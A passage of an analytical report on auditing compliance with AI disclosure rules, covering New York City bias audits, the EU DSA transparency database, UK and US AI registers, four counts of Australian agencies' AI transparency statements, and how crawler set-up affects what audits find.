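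Another New York bill could supply the missing estimate of AI use. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report to the state each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices. Both houses of the state legislature passed it in June, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026), but its supporters were still waiting for the governor's decision in early September (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026). Even honest reports would give only a rough guide to which employers Local Law 144 covers unless they described how much weight employers give to their tools.

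The most modest reply is to report only what the auditor found, such as "18 of 391 employers posted an audit". Wright and colleagues do this and call the result an affirmative compliance rate, but "disclosure rate" would be safer, since they also say that they cannot know what percentage of employers comply. The figure still shows how often a job seeker will find an audit, and repeated counts of the same employers would show whether publication is becoming more common. But a fall in the rate could mean either that employers were ignoring the law or that they had stopped using the tools.

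The documents that employers do post can also expose some breaches. An employer that posts a notice has said it uses a covered tool, so it should also have an audit. In the Cornell study, 13 employers posted notices and 11 posted both documents, so at most two posted a notice without an audit. Software could look for notices without audits across thousands of sites, and a regulator would have good reason to question those employers.

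An old audit is weaker evidence of a violation. An employer must stop using a tool once its last audit is more than a year old, but must keep the results online for at least six months after last using the tool. A 15-month-old audit on a careers page could therefore belong to an employer that stopped using its tool on time and is following the rule.

A regulator can demand information that an outside researcher cannot. The commissioner of New York's consumer and worker protection department has subpoena power, and the department now has more staff and a new data division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). But Local Law 144 relies on complaints, and the department asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which an applicant may have no way of knowing. A state audit found that the department, too, had trouble identifying breaches when employers did not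 disclose their use of AI, according to a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

### Which AI rules have this problem

Null compliance is most likely when a duty depends on hidden use of AI. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notices about AI in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). In September, California passed a law requiring employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Outsiders can see a layoff but not its cause. Australia's new duty to describe automated decisions in privacy policies has the same weakness, because it depends on what an organisation's programs do with personal information.

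The problem is much smaller when a rule binds a named class of organisations. Australia's AI transparency standard applies to federal agencies, and even an agency that uses no AI has to say so. If an agency is on a correct list of the agencies covered, has had its three months to comply and has published nothing, it is in breach.

Other rules fall between these extremes:

| Rule | What creates the duty | What a missing disclosure shows |
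|---|---|---|
| New York City bias audits | How much an employer relies on a hiring tool | Very little |
| California layoff disclosures | Whether automation caused the layoff | Very little |
| Australian privacy policies | Whether programs make or shape significant decisions | Very little, unless other evidence reveals the programs |
| EU chatbot notices | Whether an AI system talks directly to people | A probable breach, if testing shows that the system is AI and this is not obvious |
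| EU training-data summaries | Whether a company has put a general-purpose model on the market | A probable breach for a publicly released model, once its deadline has passed |
| Australian AI transparency statements | Whether the body is a covered federal agency | A breach, if the list is correct and the grace period is over |

Even when a rule applies to a named class of organisations, their reports can have gaps that outsiders cannot see. New York City requires its own agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, so anyone can see whether an agency has filed a report. But a state review covered by City & State (2026) noted that the city relies on the agencies to say which tools they have. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an agency has left one out.

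## The case for making organisations file disclosures in a register

New York employers post their bias audits on their own websites, and the Cornell students who searched for them often ran out of time. A register is a public database, usually run by a government body, in which organisations file their disclosures on a standard form. It would make searching for disclosures on separate websites unnecessary. An auditor could download every entry at once, sort them by date and compare the answers to each question, with much less need for a crawler or a language model.

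Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian centre for research on automated decision-making, had the same difficulty finding federal agencies' AI transparency statements. The centre's *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI* argues that a statement somewhere deep in a website "cannot be called transparency" if determined university researchers cannot easily find it. The article contrasts Australia with the United States, where federal agencies must publicly register their AI systems or stop using them. The centre repeated the complaint in *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). About a month later, the DTA announced its central list of links, although it does not validate the statements.

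New York State's comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, has criticised New York City for lacking a complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city's technology office publishes an annual list based on agencies' own reports, and says the March 2026 edition documented a record number of tools. The city council has ordered a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse the tools and take complaints from the public. The new office was due by June, but by late summer the city had announced little beyond a budget for six positions.

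### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The largest test of compulsory filing is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms. It requires a platform that removes or restricts a user's content to give that user a statement of reasons. The platform must also send an anonymised copy to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. The largest platforms filed first, and the duty widened to others in February 2024. Each record includes the action, the grounds for it, whether software detected the content, and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

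The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counts 3.8 billion records explaining decisions by 367 active platforms over 180 days, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. A crawler could not have collected these explanations from public websites, because without the database platforms would send each one only to the user concerned. *Trading nuance for scale?*, which analysed 439 million early records, concludes that the database helps researchers and civil society oversee platforms despite its shortcomings.

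The largest platforms also publish periodic transparency reports on their moderation, which researchers can compare with the records the platforms file. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, did this with all 353 million records that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. X marked every one of its records as involving no automation, but in its own report it attributed 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of its actions on accounts to automated means. TikTok reported that 45% of its removals of non-advertising content were automated, but the figure in the database was 95%. The reports and the database covered only partly overlapping periods, which could explain a small difference but hardly one of 50 percentage points.

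The Commission then standardised the transparency reports from July 2025 and aligned them with the database. Officials said that this would allow consistency checks between the two, according to Creatives Unite. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, ran such checks on 630 million records from the second half of 2025. They found substantial inconsistencies at all eight platforms. The table gives the number of actions that six of them took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms:

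| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The comparison required no inside information, and a regulator could ask LinkedIn or YouTube to explain the gap. But it cannot show which number is right, or reveal actions that a platform left out of both. Official statistics can expose other errors. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, more than the country's residents (about 18 million), enterprises (8.5 million) and monthly foreign tourists (2 million) combined.

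The database also dates each record when it arrives, whereas a web page may have no date or a wrong one. Trujillo and colleagues could therefore measure how long platforms took to file, which the law requires them to do "without undue delay". X filed nothing on 52 days of the half-year, and its median delay was 30.9 days. LinkedIn filed every day with almost no delay, although its count was implausibly low.

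A missing record is harder to interpret, because null compliance can also occur in a register. In the first 100 days, Google Shopping filed more than a billion records, the fashion retailer Zalando filed nine and Wikipedia filed none. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automated Transparency* that a low count does not by itself prove a breach, since outsiders do not know how many decisions a platform made.

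### Why a standard form does not produce standard answers

When Kaushal and colleagues examined the database's form in January 2024, it had 33 fields about the moderated content and the decision. Eight were always compulsory, eleven were compulsory in certain circumstances and eight were optional. The documentation did not make clear whether platforms had to fill in the other six. The form had no field for how a user could contest the decision, although the DSA requires a statement of reasons to include this.

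Platforms tend to leave optional fields blank. None of the eight social media companies filled in the optional content language field in the first 100 days, even though most of them probably had the information. Trujillo and colleagues presume that the companies wanted to avoid the extra work.

Compulsory fields can also fail because companies interpret them differently. Facebook reported that it had removed 94% of violating content automatically, yet it filed nearly all its decisions as partly automated and none as fully automated. Trujillo's team suggests that Facebook may have counted its staff's checks on the software's accuracy as human involvement. The team disagrees with that interpretation because no person takes part in the individual decision. Snapchat recorded several hundred notices from "trusted flaggers", a status that EU countries grant to expert organisations, before any country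 had granted it. Snapchat already had its own programme with the same name.

Some questions have more than one true answer. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out that the database's categories overlap. A platform that removes a post for breaking an age restriction could choose "protection of minors" or "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", because both have a subcategory for age restrictions. The second, more general category is the most reported, according to the European Commission. Two platforms could therefore remove identical posts and appear to be enforcing different rules.

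Software can reject some bad entries before publication, and the 2026 study recommends that the Commission make such checks compulsory. They would have caught TikTok's use of country codes in place of language codes, such as Ireland's code for the Irish language, but not Facebook's reading of "partly automated". "Partly automated" was a valid answer on the form, so preventing that problem requires a clearer definition of the term.

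Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *Big data, small answers*. After analysing 3.52 billion records, they conclude that the database falls short of its objectives, partly because it lacks data that outsiders would need to scrutinise the decisions. For example, it omits the moderated content for privacy reasons, so a researcher can count how often a platform removed "hate speech" but cannot read the posts to check whether the label fits.

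### Government registers of AI

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, published in 2021, gives public bodies a template for describing their algorithmic tools and a central website for publishing the descriptions. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public.

For years, few bodies filed. According to Computer Weekly, the website held seven records in March 2024, and only eight of the 32 organisations that answered a National Audit Office survey said they always or usually complied. The standard became mandatory for central government departments and their associated public bodies in 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the total has since reached 125 records.

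The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* states that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified as of March that year. It calls this "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. That goes too far, because the count leaves out the associated public bodies, which the standard also covers, and any tools that departments had failed to identify.

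The US federal government has a much larger register. An executive order and a later statute require agencies to list their uses of AI, and the combined inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. This growth is a poor measure of how much AI use has grown. NASA's entries rose by about 2,260% to 425 in 2025, which implies that it listed only about 18 the year before. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the overall rise probably came from better reporting, new uses and NASA's increase.

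In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) tried to follow individual uses of AI from year to year. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, and agencies often renamed their systems, so the researchers had to match entries by title and description. They linked 1,332 entries between 2024 and 2025. An entry without a match might describe a new system or an old one under a new name.

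Agencies also decide how much they have to report, because how they classify each use determines which further questions they must answer. Of 272 uses that agencies had labelled as affecting people's rights or safety in 2024, 44 fell outside the new "high-impact" category in 2025, so agencies no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. Most of these entries gave no reason for the change, or only a template sentence. New York employers similarly decide for themselves whether a hiring tool "substantially assists" them.

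Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, a saved version of each release and a written reason for every reclassification. Software could then find each use that was no longer classed as high-impact and collect the agency's explanation.

### Cost, secrecy and self-reporting

Filing takes time. The Open Government Partnership, an international body, reports that UK departments had to sift through large amounts of data to work out what to record. A mandate alone did not bring immediate results, and the government later offered public bodies support sessions to help them map their tools.

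Much of that work is finding out what AI an organisation uses, which an honest disclosure requires wherever it is published. How much work filing adds depends on the form. An organisation that has already published a statement could file a link, a date and a contact address in minutes. The UK template asks for far more, including operational details and impacts. A short form is therefore better if the register only has to help people find disclosures, while a longer one is worth the extra work if auditors need to compare the answers.

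Officials also worry that detailed records could help attackers, and the UK government is studying how to balance openness against cyber threats. A register can let organisations withhold some information while still showing that it was withheld. Das and colleagues distinguish answers that an agency has withheld from those that are blank, unknown or not applicable, and they want public files to show the same distinction.

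The more serious objection is that organisations write their own entries. The US Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it reviewed, as Das and colleagues note. But organisations also write their own website statements, so a register is no worse in this respect, and its dated answers are easier to contradict.

Review and penalties could improve the entries. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that the UK standard has neither. In China, companies must register certain public-facing AI services before launch, and regulators can block services that don't meet the requirements, which gives them more power to correct an entry than regulators have in the UK. But the Chinese public sees only brief summaries of what companies file, while the UK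 publishes its records in full, so outside auditors have much less to work with in China.

### Using a register and a crawler together

Evidence from outside a register can reveal what is missing from it. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, compiled its own list of automated tools in government, *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023), which had 55 entries by October 2023. Five months later, the official website had seven records. Some of the 55 tools may fall outside the official standard, but the government could check those missing from its website. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) looks for signs of AI-written text in documents that governments publish. This can reveal routine use that no agency has declared, though an inventory entry gives more reliable detail about a particular system.

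A crawler can do a similar job where a rule requires organisations to disclose on their websites as well as in a register. Suppose the invented city of Port Ellery requires employers to post their bias audits online and file them with the city. The register lists 120 employers. A crawler searches every employer's website and finds audits for 90 employers, 75 of whom are also in the register.

For the 45 employers that filed but whose audits the crawler did not find, a city official can follow the link in the filing to check whether the audit is missing from the website or the crawler overlooked it. The city needs to remind the 15 employers that posted an audit without filing it, or ask them why they didn't file. For the remaining 75, software can compare the filed and posted versions and flag any differences in dates or results.

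The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many disclosures both methods missed. The register contains 75 of the 90 employers that the crawler found, or five in six. If it contains the same share of all employers that have disclosed an audit, then 144 employers have disclosed one. The two methods together found 135, so both missed about nine.

This calculation assumes that employers who file are no more likely than others to post their audits where a crawler can find them. Careful employers probably do both, so the true number is likely higher than nine. The estimate also leaves out any employer that uses a hiring tool and has disclosed nothing. Port Ellery would need complaints, inspections or information from the companies that sell the tools to find these employers.

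## Which organisations are covered: one Australian rule counted four ways

Australia's AI transparency standard binds a named class of federal agencies, which should make it among the easiest AI rules to audit. In four counts made between August 2025 and June 2026, the share of bodies with a statement ranged from 45% to 100%. Most of the difference arose because the counters used different lists of bodies.

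### The four counts

The lowest figure came from ADM+S, the centre whose researchers had struggled to find the statements. In August 2025 they started with a list of 224 federal bodies that the privacy regulator, the OAIC, had given them. They found links to 101 statements and reported a compliance rate of "around 45%", adding that for some of the bodies on the list the rule recommends a statement but doesn't require one.

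In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) made their count in November 2025 to build the AITS-101 dataset. They took 194 bodies from the government's online directory, then removed 20 in defence and intelligence and one that no longer existed after a reorganisation. They found transparency statements for 101 of the remaining 173, or 58%.

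That same month, the DTA gave the ADM+S team its own list of 92 bodies. The researchers understood that these were all the bodies the DTA considered bound by the policy, and that the DTA believed all 92 had complied (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026, *AI Transparency in Practice*).

The fourth count comes from the APS AI Tracker at the Australian National University, which checks the statements every day. Swift (2025), in *Tracking APS AI Transparency Statements*, took the tracker's list of agencies from the Australian Public Service Commission, which is responsible for the public service workforce. In June 2026, the tracker's *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* showed 126 agencies, of which 112 had published statements, three had not and 11 were exempt.

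| Count | Date of search | List | How the counters found statements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM+S | From August 2025 | 224 bodies from the privacy regulator | Google searches, then a search of each website by software and by hand | 101 of 224 (45%) |
| Pan and colleagues | November 2025 | 173 bodies from the government directory | Each website's search box, or browsing by hand | 101 of 173 (58%) |
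| DTA, as understood by Weatherall and colleagues | November 2025 | 92 bodies it considered bound | Agencies must send the DTA a link when they publish | 92 of 92 (100%) |
| APS AI Tracker | June 2026 | 126 agencies from the Public Service Commission | Daily automated visits | 112 of 126 (89%), or 112 of 115 without exempt bodies (97%) |

### List, search effort and date

ADM+S and Pan's team both found 101 statements, though not necessarily the same ones. The 13-point gap between their rates therefore comes entirely from dividing by different totals, 224 and 173.

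The OAIC did not design its list of 224 entries for this purpose. Three entries did not correspond to a single body, and another was the Attorney-General, a minister whose department was already on the list. Weatherall and colleagues could match only 198 entries to a website in the official directory. Dividing the same 101 statements by 198 gives a rate of 51%.

The list also omitted ten bodies that were on the DTA's list. Weatherall's team judged five of the ten to be in scope, including the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the Australian National Audit Office. If an auditor had relied on the incomplete list, even a better crawler would never have visited those bodies' websites.

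Search effort also made a large difference. The ADM+S team's first program, which ran repeated Google searches, extracted the text of only 29 statements. That would have given a rate of 13%, compared with 45% after the team searched each body's website. Pan's team accepted only documents titled "AI Transparency Statement" or something very close, so it counted a body that described its AI use under a different title as having no statement.

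The date of the count matters most in the first few months after the deadline. According to Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test*, 55 non-corporate entities met the deadline of 28 February 2025. By March 2026, the DTA reported that all 94 agencies subject to the standard had published. If the same 94 were in scope at the deadline, the rate rose from 59% to 100% in 13 months.

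But timing explains little of the difference between the three counts made in 2025. Through the DTA's list, Weatherall's team found ten statements missing from its original data, all dated before the team started searching in August. The team had missed nine of them because the bodies that published them were not on its own list. The tenth belonged to the Bureau of Meteorology, which was moving to a new website at the time.

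### Which bodies the rule binds

The standard binds only non-corporate entities, although the policy behind it encourages corporate ones to comply too. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025) takes its definition of a non-corporate entity from the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act (PGPA Act).

An auditor can therefore start with the government's own list of bodies under that Act. The Department of Finance's *Flipchart of PGPA Act Commonwealth entities and companies* (2026) lists 197 bodies on 1 July 2026: 106 non-corporate entities, 74 corporate entities and 17 companies. Six of the 106 belong to the defence portfolio and four to the intelligence community, which leaves 96 in scope, close to the DTA's figure of 94 from March.

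Pan's team intended to count only non-corporate entities outside defence and intelligence. Since there are fewer than 100 of these, the 173 bodies they counted must have included many that had no duty to publish. Some of the 72 "missing" statements were therefore not breaches.

The same check helps with the most worrying finding of the ADM+S study. After removing the obvious exemptions, Weatherall and colleagues still had 30 bodies that might be in scope but had no statement they could find. They also found statements from 23 bodies that the DTA had not listed, and thought it hard to see why most of these would not be bound. The Department of Finance's list suggests an answer:

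| Legal position in July 2026 | The 30 bodies with no statement found | The 23 bodies with a statement but not on the DTA's list |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate entity | 17 | 14 |
| Not listed as a separate entity | 12 | 7 |
| Non-corporate entity in the defence portfolio | 0 | 1 |
| Non-corporate entity in scope | 1 | 1 |

The 17 corporate entities include the Reserve Bank, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority and the Australian Renewable Energy Agency. Weatherall's team thought the renewable energy agency should be bound, but the Department of Finance's *List of Commonwealth entities and companies* (2026) classifies it as corporate, so the policy only encourages it to publish. The 12 bodies not listed separately are mostly tribunals, boards and commissioners, such as the Takeovers Panel and the Gene Technology Regulator. A larger department's statement may cover some of them.

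Only one of the 30, the Net Zero Economy Authority, was a non-corporate entity in scope. It was not on the DTA's list in November 2025, but the DTA's register included it as a mandatory publisher in March 2026. The Australian Skills Quality Authority was also missing from the November list and appeared as mandatory in March, but it had already published a statement when the researchers looked.

The DTA's list also contained the opposite error, recording a statement from the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which stopped operating in 2014. The researchers could find neither a statement nor a website. According to the Department of Finance's *Table of Changes to the Flipchart* (2026), the agency remained a legal entity until 1 January 2026, which may explain why it was still on the list. It may have had a legal duty to publish a statement, although it had no AI use to describe.

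These corrections allow a more accurate compliance rate for late 2025. Excluding the defunct agency, we assume that the other 91 bodies on the DTA's list had published. If all 30 doubtful bodies were in scope and in breach, compliance would have been 91 out of 121, or 75%. Checking their legal type rules out 29 of them. Counting the Skills Quality Authority, which had published, and the Net Zero Economy Authority, which apparently had not, gives 92 out of 93, or 99%.

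This calculation depends on the DTA's records, and the researchers' own totals are slightly inconsistent, since they counted 110 statements and 100 bodies without one but list only 208 bodies. Still, almost every agency in scope appears to have published a statement by late 2025. The early figure of 45% gave a misleading impression of how many agencies had broken the rule, although the researchers were right that the statements were hard to find.

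A few bodies are still hard to classify. Weatherall's team considered the parliamentary departments out of scope because they are not part of the executive, but the DTA lists their statements as mandatory. Information Age described the Australian Federal Police as exempt, but the DTA's register lists its statement as mandatory too.

The Australian Federal Police also show how a list made for another purpose can leave out an agency. They had published a statement by March 2025, but the APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* (2026) records that the tracker began following it only on 7 June 2026. The force does not employ its staff under the Public Service Act, so it may not have been on the Public Service Commission's list.

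Even a correct list goes out of date. The Australian Centre for Disease Control became a separate entity on 1 January 2026 and had three months to publish. It was not on the DTA's register on 26 March, shortly before that period ended. The Department of Finance's *Changes to the PGPA Act Flipchart and List* (2026) records that the Australian Energy Regulator became a separate entity on 1 July. An auditor should save a dated copy of the list and record when each body's duty began.

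### Choosing a list of private companies

No government publishes an equivalent list for most private-sector AI rules. Whether a rule covers a company may depend on its revenue, its number of employees or customers, or what it does with AI. Australia's new privacy-policy duty generally depends on both a company's turnover and whether it uses automated decisions.

Tallow Creek Lending, an invented company, uses a program to reject loan applications. Its turnover is A$5 million, above the A$3 million threshold. It has a small website under the brand name QuickBarn and belongs to a holding company that has no customers. An auditor checking compliance with the new duty would want to list Tallow Creek once, with the QuickBarn website beside its name.

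A list of popular websites would probably leave it out. Such lists are convenient because a crawler can visit every entry, but they rank websites by traffic, a poor guide to turnover. They include foreign and non-commercial sites, and may count a company with five brands five times. They also over-represent organisations with more resources to spend on compliance. In the European cookie research, sites in the least popular group were more than twice as likely as the top 1,000 to lack a required banner, so an audit of popular sites alone would have overstated compliance with that rule.

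A company register would include Tallow Creek, but also its holding company and many dormant companies that resemble the preventive health agency. Registers usually record legal names rather than brands and often omit website addresses, so the auditor would still have to connect Tallow Creek to QuickBarn. Many small private companies do not publish their turnover. A national company register can also omit foreign companies that sell into the country, and charities, partnerships and sole traders that the rule may cover.

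A list of licensed lenders would be the best of the three for finding Tallow Creek. Regulators keep such lists for banks, insurers, hospitals and other licensed businesses, and the companies on them are more likely to be active and to do similar things. But a list of lenders omits employers, landlords and online shops that also automate important decisions, so a compliance rate calculated from it applies only to lending. Lists from trade associations may also contain companies that are unusually careful about the law, because membership is voluntary.

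An auditor can estimate how much a convenient list misses by drawing companies at random from the register and researching each by hand. Suppose the auditor draws 500 companies, 80 appear to be in scope, and 20 of those are on the popular-site list. That list would then cover about a quarter of the companies in scope. With a sample of 80, the true share could easily be anywhere from 15% to 35%, but even at 35% the list would be a poor basis for a national compliance rate.

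Combining lists gives better coverage if the auditor removes duplicates and decides what counts as one organisation. A department's statement may cover a small tribunal, and a group of companies may publish a single privacy policy for all its subsidiaries. If the group's policy were missing, counting every subsidiary separately would record dozens of breaches instead of one.

None of these lists shows whether a lender's program decides who gets a loan. For companies that disclose nothing and leave no other evidence of automation, the result is still null compliance.

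### Reporting a rate under several denominators

Different denominators can answer different questions. The DTA reported in March 2026 that, besides the 94 agencies in scope, 20 other bodies had published voluntarily. Comparing those figures with the Department of Finance's total of 197 bodies gives three rates:

| Bodies counted | With a statement | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies in scope | 94 of 94 | 100% |
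| Other federal bodies | 20 of 103 | 19% |
| All federal bodies | 114 of 197 | 58% |

The last two rates are approximate because the total dates from July and at least one voluntary publisher, Health Direct, is not among the 197. The difference between 100% and 19% suggests that requiring bodies to publish works much better than encouraging them to, but it doesn't prove this, because the other bodies include intelligence agencies and military welfare funds, which may have less reason to publish.

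The wider rates also show gaps that a compliance rate does not. The National Disability Insurance Agency runs Australia's disability support scheme, but it is a corporate entity and had no statement when Information Age and Weatherall's team looked. Information Age reported that the agency had invited bids for technology to predict people's support needs, and that suppliers could propose using AI. People who depend on the scheme could not learn this from a compliance rate, even if it were 100%.

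With private companies, the auditor also has to report on those whose status is uncertain. Imagine an audit of 1,000 lenders under the Australian privacy rule. Public evidence shows that 400 are in scope, and 220 of these describe their automated decisions. Another 350 might be in scope, of which 70 do so. The remaining 250 are too small to be covered and disclose nothing. The auditor could report four figures:

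- Among lenders known to be in scope, 220 of 400 comply (55%).
- At worst, the 280 uncertain lenders without a disclosure are all in scope and the 70 with one are not, so 220 of 680 comply (32%).
- At best, the 70 are in scope and the 280 are not, so 290 of 470 comply (62%).
- A customer who picks a lender at random from the full list has a 29% chance of finding a disclosure.

The 55% may not be typical of all lenders in scope, because a company that advertises instant automated decisions could be more willing to describe them in its privacy policy.

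Counting voluntary disclosures can inflate the compliance rate. The APS AI Tracker counts the museum at Old Parliament House as having published, although the DTA lists its statement as voluntary. If an auditor counts volunteers that publish but excludes as exempt those that don't, the rate can only stay the same or rise. This makes little difference for Australian agencies, because nearly all those in scope have published. But suppose that 60 of 100 companies in scope publish a disclosure and 40 companies outside the rule publish one voluntarily. Adding the volunteers to both the numerator and the denominator raises the rate from 60% to 71%, even though no company in scope has changed its behaviour.

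If auditors publish the full list, with each organisation's status and the reason for it, others can correct such choices. ANU Cybernetics calls the tracker's sorting of agencies a "best-effort reading" of their obligations. Weatherall and colleagues named all 30 of their doubtful bodies, so anyone with the Department of Finance's list can check each one.

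## Whether a crawler finds what a visitor would find

Even with a correct list of organisations, an audit can go wrong if its crawler receives different pages from what an ordinary visitor sees. A website may vary its content by the visitor's country, block software that looks like a bot, or hide part of a page until someone clicks. An auditor who overlooks this may record a published disclosure as missing.

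Most experiments on this problem have measured advertising trackers and other "third parties", the outside companies whose content a page loads. A page's third parties change far more often than a published statement should, so these experiments show how much a crawler's set-up matters but not how many AI disclosures it would miss.

### Country and consent

In *Exploring the Cookieverse* (2023), Rasaii, Singh and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites from cloud servers in Germany, Sweden, India, Brazil, South Africa, Australia and on both coasts of the United States. Their software found a cookie banner on about 47% of sites when it visited from the EU, but on fewer than 30% from elsewhere. Before any click, 43% of sites set more tracking cookies for visitors outside the EU than for those inside it.

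AI notices could vary with the visitor's location. A company might show its chatbot notice only to visitors from the EU, where the law requires one. An auditor using a server in Virginia would then wrongly flag the chatbot as non-compliant.

The crawler's response to a consent banner also affects what it finds. In the same study, sites set on average 5.5 times as many third-party cookies after the software clicked "accept". Jha, Trevisan and colleagues (2022), in *The Internet with Privacy Policies*, built a crawler called Priv-Accept to compare pages before and after consent. It opens a page in a browser with no stored cookies and checks the text of each element against a list of phrases such as "Got it". If it finds a match, it clicks the element and visits the page again.

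Priv-Accept got past about 90% of banners. The number of trackers rose sharply after consent, in some cases up to 70, and pages with many trackers and advertisements took two or three times as long to load.

A crawler that ignores consent banners can show a false trend. HTTP Archive, a public project that regularly visits popular websites and stores the results, does not click on the banners. In its records of 9,196 European sites, the share with at least one tracker appeared to drop abruptly after the GDPR took effect. Jha and colleagues attribute the drop to the banners, because many sites now wait for consent before loading trackers. They cite Hu and colleagues, who found over 10% fewer third parties in automated visits after the GDPR, but no significant long-term fall in third-party cookies among 15 real users.

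The main risk for an auditor looking for a written disclosure is a site that shows its content only after the visitor consents. Jha and colleagues warn that web archives may miss such content. A crawler that does not click the consent banner would save the banner instead of the disclosure behind it.

Agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose links and buttons, can accept cookies without being told to. In *Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026), one agent was told to dismiss anything that blocked the page. Across 445 sites, it clicked an explicit "accept" button 201 times and a "reject" button once. An auditor who wants to know what happens to people who refuse cookies would have to give such an agent a fixed rule to reject them.

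### Sites that refuse crawlers

Websites block bots to protect their data and prevent overload, among other reasons. Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Realistic and Reproducible Web Crawl Measurements*, tested how much blocking depends on the crawler's connection and browser. They opened the home pages of 25,000 popular sites through a cloud provider, a university network and a home connection. On each network they used two browsers, one plainly automated and one that hid the usual signs of automation. All six visits to a site started at almost the same moment, and the team repeated the crawl three times.

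The cloud connection failed every time on 72 sites that always loaded through the other networks. The plain automated browser failed every time on 69 sites that always loaded in the disguised browser. Each group is about 0.3% of the list, too small to change a compliance rate much.

But Jueckstock's team opened only home pages, and organisations often publish their AI disclosures deeper in their sites. Sakib and colleagues followed links within 2,000 popular sites and found a much larger effect. On sites where every crawler recorded at least six pages, a browser controlled by a standard automation tool was refused on 0.2% of home pages but 10.4% of the next five pages.

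The team also asked 26 people to browse some of the sites. On the inner pages that both the people and the crawlers visited, people met refusals at most 0.4% of the time, while crawlers using the standard tool met them between 3.9% and 7.2% of the time.

Suppose 100 organisations have each published a statement on an inner page of their site. If 10 of the sites refuse a crawler access to that page, and the auditor records each refusal as a missing statement, the audit will report 90% compliance when the true rate is 100%.

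The standard crawler was also refused more often on inner pages that came through Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other organisations' websites. It was refused on 21.6% of those pages and 4.3% of other inner pages. If one government used such a service for its agencies' sites and another did not, the first could look less compliant for a reason unrelated to its disclosures.

Refusals rose by 10.1 percentage points after the home page with the standard tool, but by only 1.8 points with a version modified to avoid detection. Disguising the browser's technical profile or imitating mouse movements barely helped.

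Even these figures understate the problem, because Sakib's team counted only two standard error codes as refusals. Some sites instead return a page that looks ordinary to software but contains a puzzle to prove that the visitor is human. This kind of refusal is more likely to mislead an audit, because the crawler appears to have loaded a page with no disclosure on it.

### Crawlers compared with people

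*The Representativeness of Automated Web Crawls as a Surrogate for Human Browsing* (Zeber, Bird and colleagues, 2020) is the largest comparison of crawls with real browsing. The researchers recorded 30 million site visits by about 52,000 consenting Firefox users over two separate weeks in July and August 2019. During the same period, they sent a crawler to more than 100,000 pages on popular sites.

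On the popular sites, the crawler contacted a median of 11.6 third-party domains and people's browsers contacted 4.5. Of the third parties that either the crawler or a user's browser contacted on a site, a median of 20% were contacted by both. A crawler starts each visit with an empty browser, whereas people's browsers already hold cookies and saved files, which may explain part of the difference.

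In the newer study by Sakib and colleagues, ordinary crawlers found 58% to 68% of the tracking companies that the 26 participants had encountered on the same pages. The agents found 82% to 87%, but about half of what they recorded did not appear in the participants' visits.

The excess arose partly because the agents spent around 25 seconds on a page, while people typically spent between five and seven. When the researchers ignored everything that happened after the person would have left, one agent's excess disappeared and the other's shrank from 76% to 28%. A crawler that waits longer may therefore find more than a typical visitor would. That is a flaw in a study of what people encounter, but an advantage when checking whether an organisation has published something.

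Results also vary when nothing about the crawler changes. Zeber's team ran 15 identical crawls of 1,000 popular sites at the same time from one server. The number of third parties hardly varied, but any two crawls shared only about 90% of third-party domains and 81% of the exact addresses. Crawls run further apart in time differed more. Two crawls a week apart typically shared less than half of the addresses of scripts that try to identify a visitor's browser, compared with over 80% for simultaneous crawls.

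An AI transparency statement should not come and go from day to day, so if a crawler finds one on Monday, misses it on Tuesday and finds it again on Wednesday, the most likely explanation is a fault on Tuesday. Such faults are common. Jueckstock's team recorded failures on 16.6% of its 450,000 visits, although it also counted pages that loaded properly but whose data took too long to save. An audit that visits each site only once cannot detect a temporary fault.

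### Statements that software could not read

A crawler can find the right page and still miss the statement. The Google search program that Weatherall and colleagues first used in Australia extracted the text of only 29 statements. When they changed it to collect links instead of text, it returned 110.

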